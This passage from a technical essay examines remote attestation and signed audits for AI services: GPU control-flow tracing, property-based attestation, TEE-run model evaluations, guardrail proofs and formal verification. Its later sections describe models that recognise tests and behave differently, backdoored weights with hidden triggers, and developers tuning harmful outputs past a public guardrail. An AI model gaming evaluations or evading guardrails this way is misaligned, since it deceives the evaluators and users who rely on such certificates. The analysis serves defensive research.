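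Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware can trace a CPU's branches with less than 5% overhead, according to the researchers, but NVIDIA offers no comparable public feature for its GPUs.

### Can the record itself be trusted?

An attacker who controls the recorder can make any path look permitted. WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software, and its recorder runs in the same process as the program it watches. A hijacked GPU kernel may also be able to write to the memory that holds the records and erase the evidence before the CPU reads it. Lindenmeier and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to find the records in memory, and that sending them more often leaves less time to change them. They acknowledge that this makes tampering less likely but does not rule it out.

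Runtime evidence still depends on load-time measurement. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, describes runtime attestation as a last line of defence that needs a trusted foundation for measuring, storing keys and signing reports. In a confidential VM, the launch digest could identify the software that records runtime evidence, but the verifier would still have to make all the earlier assumptions about firmware, signing keys and reference values.

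The records can also reveal private data. In the syringe pump, the number of times a loop ran showed which key the user appeared to have pressed, which helped the verifier detect an attack but also exposed the user's input. The TDXRay attack reconstructed prompts from the parts of the cache that a language model's software used, and a complete record of the same software's branches could reveal at least as much. A service could check the records in a second TEE and release only the result, but users would then have to verify that TEE too.

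### Attacks that leave the path unchanged

Some attacks need no forbidden jump. Abera and colleagues describe a program that reads data from an address and sends it over a network. If an attacker replaces the address with that of a private key, the program sends out the key while following its usual path. C-FLAT and ScaRR do not cover such attacks, and WarpGuard covers changes to data only when they affect a GPU kernel's code or its launch.

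AI services are particularly exposed to this limitation because GPU kernels that multiply matrices usually take the same branches whatever the numbers are. If somebody overwrites a model's weights, later requests can follow permitted paths and still produce wrong answers. A verifier could detect the damage from its records only by catching the attack that changed the weights. WarpGuard is designed to detect the version of Guo's attack that reuses existing code, but it does not address the version that injects new code, which did more damage.

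WarpGuard also excludes generated code, since a graph computed in advance cannot cover a GPU kernel that is generated later. This rules out much of what PyTorch and Triton run. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave JIT compilation to future work. A measured compiler might produce a graph along with each GPU kernel, but the verifier would then have to trust the compiler to produce a graph that matches the kernel.

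Even a complete record would not show that the program gave the right answer. The verifier gets the graph of permitted paths from the approved program, so the graph includes the program's mistakes and any back doors. For example, firmware that compares only four bytes of a hash follows a permitted path when it accepts a malicious file. Similarly, a model trained to respond to a secret keyword can run exactly the GPU kernels that the policy allows.

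### Use in AI data centres

Inspecting operating-system kernels is closer to practical use than control-flow attestation. The gateway project used a version of LKIM from the company Invary and tested it on an ordinary Linux computer. An AI company could run similar software on its servers to check the operating system, but it would not check the model server or the GPU. The safer arrangement for confidential VMs is still only a design.

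WarpGuard is a research prototype for GPU programs. Lindenmeier and colleagues write that the tools it uses also work on servers with separate GPUs, but they tested WarpGuard only on the Jetson. None of the eight AI models in their tests was a language model. In Private Processing, the evidence that reaches a user's phone still concerns the software the machine loaded and does not record the path the software took as it ran.

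## Can attestation certify a property instead of an identity?

WhatsApp users want to know that the service keeps their messages private, and have little interest in a container's hash or the branches a program took. Two papers from 2004 proposed that a remote machine give evidence of such a property, so that any software with it would be acceptable. The papers differ over who decides whether the software has the property.

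### A virtual machine that checks the program

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, let a virtual machine decide whether a program has the required property. Unlike a confidential VM, this virtual machine runs individual programs written in portable code, as Java's does. It can analyse a program before running it, and can watch or restrict what the program does as it runs.

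One objection to hashes is that patches create many versions of the same program. If users can install any combination of 20 independent patches, a program has 2^20 possible versions, or about a million. A check on behaviour could accept all of them, along with competing programs from other publishers.

The prototype was a modified Java virtual machine that policed a file-sharing network. On such networks, a dishonest program could answer everyone's searches by naming a victim's computer, which would then be flooded with requests. The check had four steps:

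1. A server sends the virtual machine a small program, the protocol watcher, containing the server's rules.
2. The virtual machine passes the watcher every message that the file-sharing program tries to send.
3. The watcher checks that the program announces only its own computer's address, and that any file it offers exists on that computer.
4. The watcher informs the server of the result.

Exchanging 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the watcher.

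In this design the server supplies the rules, and the virtual machine checks whether the program follows them. The server has to trust the virtual machine, its standard libraries, the operating system and the hardware. It still identifies the software in that list by hash. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of signatures started at the operating system. Semantic attestation therefore reduces the amount of software that needs reference values but can't eliminate it. The rules that Haldar and colleagues tested were also modest. Their watcher could confirm that an offered file existed, but not that its contents matched its name.

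### A third party that vouches for the hash

Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, were worried about competition. A film distributor that checks hashes will probably approve a few common systems and turn away customers who use Linux. The two researchers also wanted to hide exact software versions from attackers. Their solution adds a certificate to the usual evidence:

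```
the machine's TPM signs:   this machine's configuration has hash S
a third party signs:       configuration S has property P
conclusion:                this machine has property P
```

The third party evaluates configurations in advance. The machine can keep S secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The machine proves that it has both signatures and that they refer to the same S.

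The verifier must trust the third party completely, as well as the TPM. If the third party certifies a bad configuration, the verifier reaches a false conclusion even though both signatures are valid. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted such misconduct to be detectable, but hiding S makes detection harder because outsiders can't tell which configuration to inspect. The third party must also withdraw a certificate when someone finds a flaw in the configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble considered short expiry dates a simple but unsatisfying answer, though Meta now uses them for its log entries.

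They also described an ideal component that would work out a configuration's properties by itself, but judged it difficult, if not impossible, to build.

### *Attestable Audits*: a signed test score

AI researchers have since given part of the third party's job to a program in a TEE. *Laminator* (2024) did this for properties such as a model's accuracy and fairness on test data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied the idea to language models. They considered a company that will not reveal its model's weights and an auditor who will not reveal the test questions, since the company could train the model on them. Their protocol works as follows:

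1. A TEE starts from a public software image, generates a key pair and produces an attestation report containing the public key.
2. The company and the auditor check the report. The company then encrypts the weights so that only the TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the rest of the software, and computes a single overall score.
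4. It signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score. It publishes the statement in a log and shuts down.
5. Another TEE, which serves users, fetches the statement and loads the model. If the model's hash does not match, it stops.
6. With each answer, this TEE signs a statement linking the model, the score, the user's prompt and the answer.

The paper's pseudocode omits the score from the data signed in step 4, although the text includes it. This is probably a slip, but a program that followed the pseudocode literally would let somebody attach a better score to a genuine signature.

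The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, which had no access to a GPU. It ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the weights quantized, or compressed, to four bits each. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, and repeated the tests on ordinary computers:

| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
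| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat, a set of user messages | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times, which is the figure for the ordinary CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

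*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) did use such a GPU, an H100 attached to a confidential VM on Intel's TDX. Its evidence for a test contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, test set and score, along with the GPU's own attestation. It also produces evidence for training and fine-tuning, so a verifier can follow a model from its training data to its answers. Its reported overheads are below 11% for common operations.

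Large training sets needed a new kind of hash. They stay on an untrusted disk, and the training program reads the records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record with its number and multiply the results, using arithmetic in a finite field:

```
dataset hash = h(record 1 || 1) × h(record 2 || 2) × h(record 3 || 3) × ...
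```

The numbers can be multiplied in any order, but if an attacker swaps two records, their numbers no longer match and the product changes. This protection can be slow. Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes with the hashing and 332 without it. When the whole collection fitted into protected memory, an ordinary hash added only seconds.

### *Attestable Audit*: examining secret software

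A later paper with almost the same title, by Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, deals with proprietary software in general. If a company keeps a program secret, outsiders can neither inspect it nor compute its reference value. Imamura's design uses two public programs that run in TEEs: a builder, which compiles the secret source code, and an auditor, which examines it. Each signs a statement:

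```
builder:  H(source), H(build settings), measurement of the compiled program
auditor:  H(source), H(build settings), H(private proofs), audit settings, verdict
```

The verifier first gets an ordinary attestation report from the running service and compares its measurement with the one in the builder's statement. It then checks that both statements contain the same hashes of the source and the build settings. If both checks pass, the verifier knows that the running program came from source code that received this verdict, without seeing the source or the program. The build does not have to be reproducible, because the builder's signature connects the source to the program. A compromised compiler inside the builder would still defeat the scheme.

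In Imamura's language-model case, the server software is public and only the weights are secret. Nothing needs compiling, so the design has no builder:

1. The auditor, in a confidential VM with a GPU, tests the weights, for example on their resistance to instructions hidden in documents.
2. It signs the score together with the hash of the weights.
3. When the service starts, the public server software hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to its attestation evidence.
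4. The verifier relies on this hash because it can inspect the server's code, and looks for the same hash in the signed score.

Imamura has only sketched this case. The prototype runs Bandit, a security scanner, on a Python script in an SGX enclave and signs the result.

An attested auditor gives better evidence than Sadeghi and Stüble's third party in one respect. An ordinary company could sign a certificate without looking at the software, whereas the attested auditor's signature shows that a known examination took place. But the developer chooses which results to present, so it could run 20 audits and show only the best two. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to specify the audits they require. The public log in Schnabl and colleagues' design would help if it contained every result, but a company that controlled the network could block a poor score from reaching the log.

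A developer that hosts the auditor's machine could use a physical attack such as TEE.fail to forge a perfect score, so Imamura recommends that a neutral company host the machine.

### What a signed score leaves open

A certificate from Schnabl and colleagues' prototype would establish that a particular model answered 51.4% of a particular set of 500 questions correctly. The model's score on other questions of the same kind could differ by about four percentage points either way through chance alone.

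For safety, rare failures matter more than the average. If a model passes all n tests, and the tests are a random sample of the requests it will later receive, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. With 500 tests this is 0.6%, or 6,000 failures per million requests. A public benchmark isn't a random sample of WhatsApp messages, so this limit would not apply to Private Processing. A set of 500 ordinary questions would also be unlikely to set off a hidden trigger in the weights.

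The score also depends on the prompt. Schnabl and colleagues measured 58.9% on MMLU for the 16-bit model, whose published score is 66.7%. They attribute the difference to prompting, because the published test included five worked examples with each question. An operator could likewise get a good score with one system prompt and serve users with another, unless the measured software fixes the prompt.

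The protocol allows a company to test a compressed copy of a model and serve users the original, with a signed statement that the copy came from the original. That statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype's results, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, although the two tests also allowed inputs of different lengths.

Another difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

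Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured an ability and not whether models use it unprompted. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to suppress its remarks about being tested, it sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.
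- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. In one of them, adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that Hua and colleagues deliberately trained to behave differently when it recognised a test.

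The last example matters most for certificates, because a dishonest company could train a model in the same way. The TEE would then test the genuine weights with the agreed questions and sign an accurate score, but the score would mislead everyone who relied on it. Honest companies have this problem too. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one advanced model because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

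One way around these problems is to check every real answer, much as Haldar and colleagues' watcher checked every message. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a developer's private AI agent in a TEE with a public guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE signs each response, so users can confirm that it passed through the guardrail. This setup made responses about a third slower on average.

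The certificate is only as useful as the guardrail. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their sample. A malicious developer can also keep testing against the public guardrail until harmful answers get through. And if the agent, which the TEE does not measure, can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

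### What a mathematical proof can establish

A formal proof is the strongest kind of property claim because it can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. However, the auditor in a TEE can't decide for every program whether it is safe.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules this out. No procedure can take any program at all and always decide correctly whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has that property or none does. To see why, take any program P and build another program, Q, that does two things:

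```
1. run P, without letting it send anything
2. send the user's messages to a stranger
```

Q leaks the messages only if P eventually finishes. A perfect leak detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes by examining the corresponding Q. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, so people can still prove properties of particular ones. A checking tool can also refuse programs it can't analyse, as Honeycomb's validator does with GPU kernels until the developer adds checks. Or the programmer can supply a proof along with the program. A tool can check the proof mechanically, even if finding it took ingenuity, because each step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules.

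This also clarifies Imamura's claim that an attested auditor can certify any computable property. Whether a program ever leaks messages is not computable in general, but an auditor can run a checker on a proof that a particular program never does. In Imamura's design, the developer can give the auditor the proof as a private input, and the verifier learns that the proof is valid without seeing it or the code.

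The best-known example of a proven system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a mathematical specification allows. The specification describes the kernel's possible states and how each request from a program may change them. A computer checked the proof, which is about 200,000 lines long and rules out buffer overflows and other errors.

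The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code. Another proof showed that the kernel can keep programs' data apart, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing, the usual way to spy on a shared cache.

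A matching hash is much more informative for such a kernel than for ordinary software, because it connects the machine to a proof about the code it runs. The other assumptions about attestation still apply. Few AI services could use the result as it stands, because their confidential VMs usually run Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no comparable proof.

The seL4 project took roughly 20 person-years, but that is a poor guide to the effort needed today, since AI models can now write much of a formal proof. Users don't need to trust the model that wrote the proof, because the proof checker rejects any faulty step. People still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

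*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to the software around a language model. Part of the system checks an agent's proposed actions before they happen, using conditions in the style of the computer scientist Tony Hoare, which state what must be true after an action if something else was true before it. For example, a rule might require that a command to delete temporary files leaves all other files unchanged. In a controlled test, the system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the researchers inserted and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. A third of the unsafe actions still got past the system, even though a computer had checked its proofs.

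### Why nobody can specify good behaviour

Rice's theorem does not rule out a similar proof for a language model, because a model that accepts inputs of limited length has a finite number of them, and in principle somebody could test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to test in practice. Even with unlimited computing power, the proof would still require a definition of a good answer.

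The specification of seL4 could be exact because it concerns things inside the computer, such as which program may use which part of memory. But to state mathematically that a summary of WhatsApp messages must be accurate and leave out nothing important, somebody would have to define what every message means and what matters to the person reading the summary. Sadeghi and Stüble faced a simpler version of this problem in 2004, when they wrote that not even the companies demanding properties could specify them formally.

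Researchers usually substitute the judgement of people or of another model. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, used a small language model to classify answers as toxic, so the certificate establishes that this classifier labelled 12 of 500 answers toxic. Proving that it would never label an answer toxic would be much harder, and even that proof would not rule out toxic answers that the classifier misses.

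Some desirable properties also depend on facts outside the computer. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* conjectures that no system can prove this about its own confidence scores without labelled data from outside. Bicakci likewise lists calibration and bias from training data among the things model attestation cannot guarantee.

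Nobody knows how to prove that a set of weights contains no hidden trigger, but programmers can write exact specifications for the ordinary software around the model. For example, a programmer could prove that the software sends every reply at the same length, which would close the channel in finding TOB-WAPI-16 whatever the model had learned.
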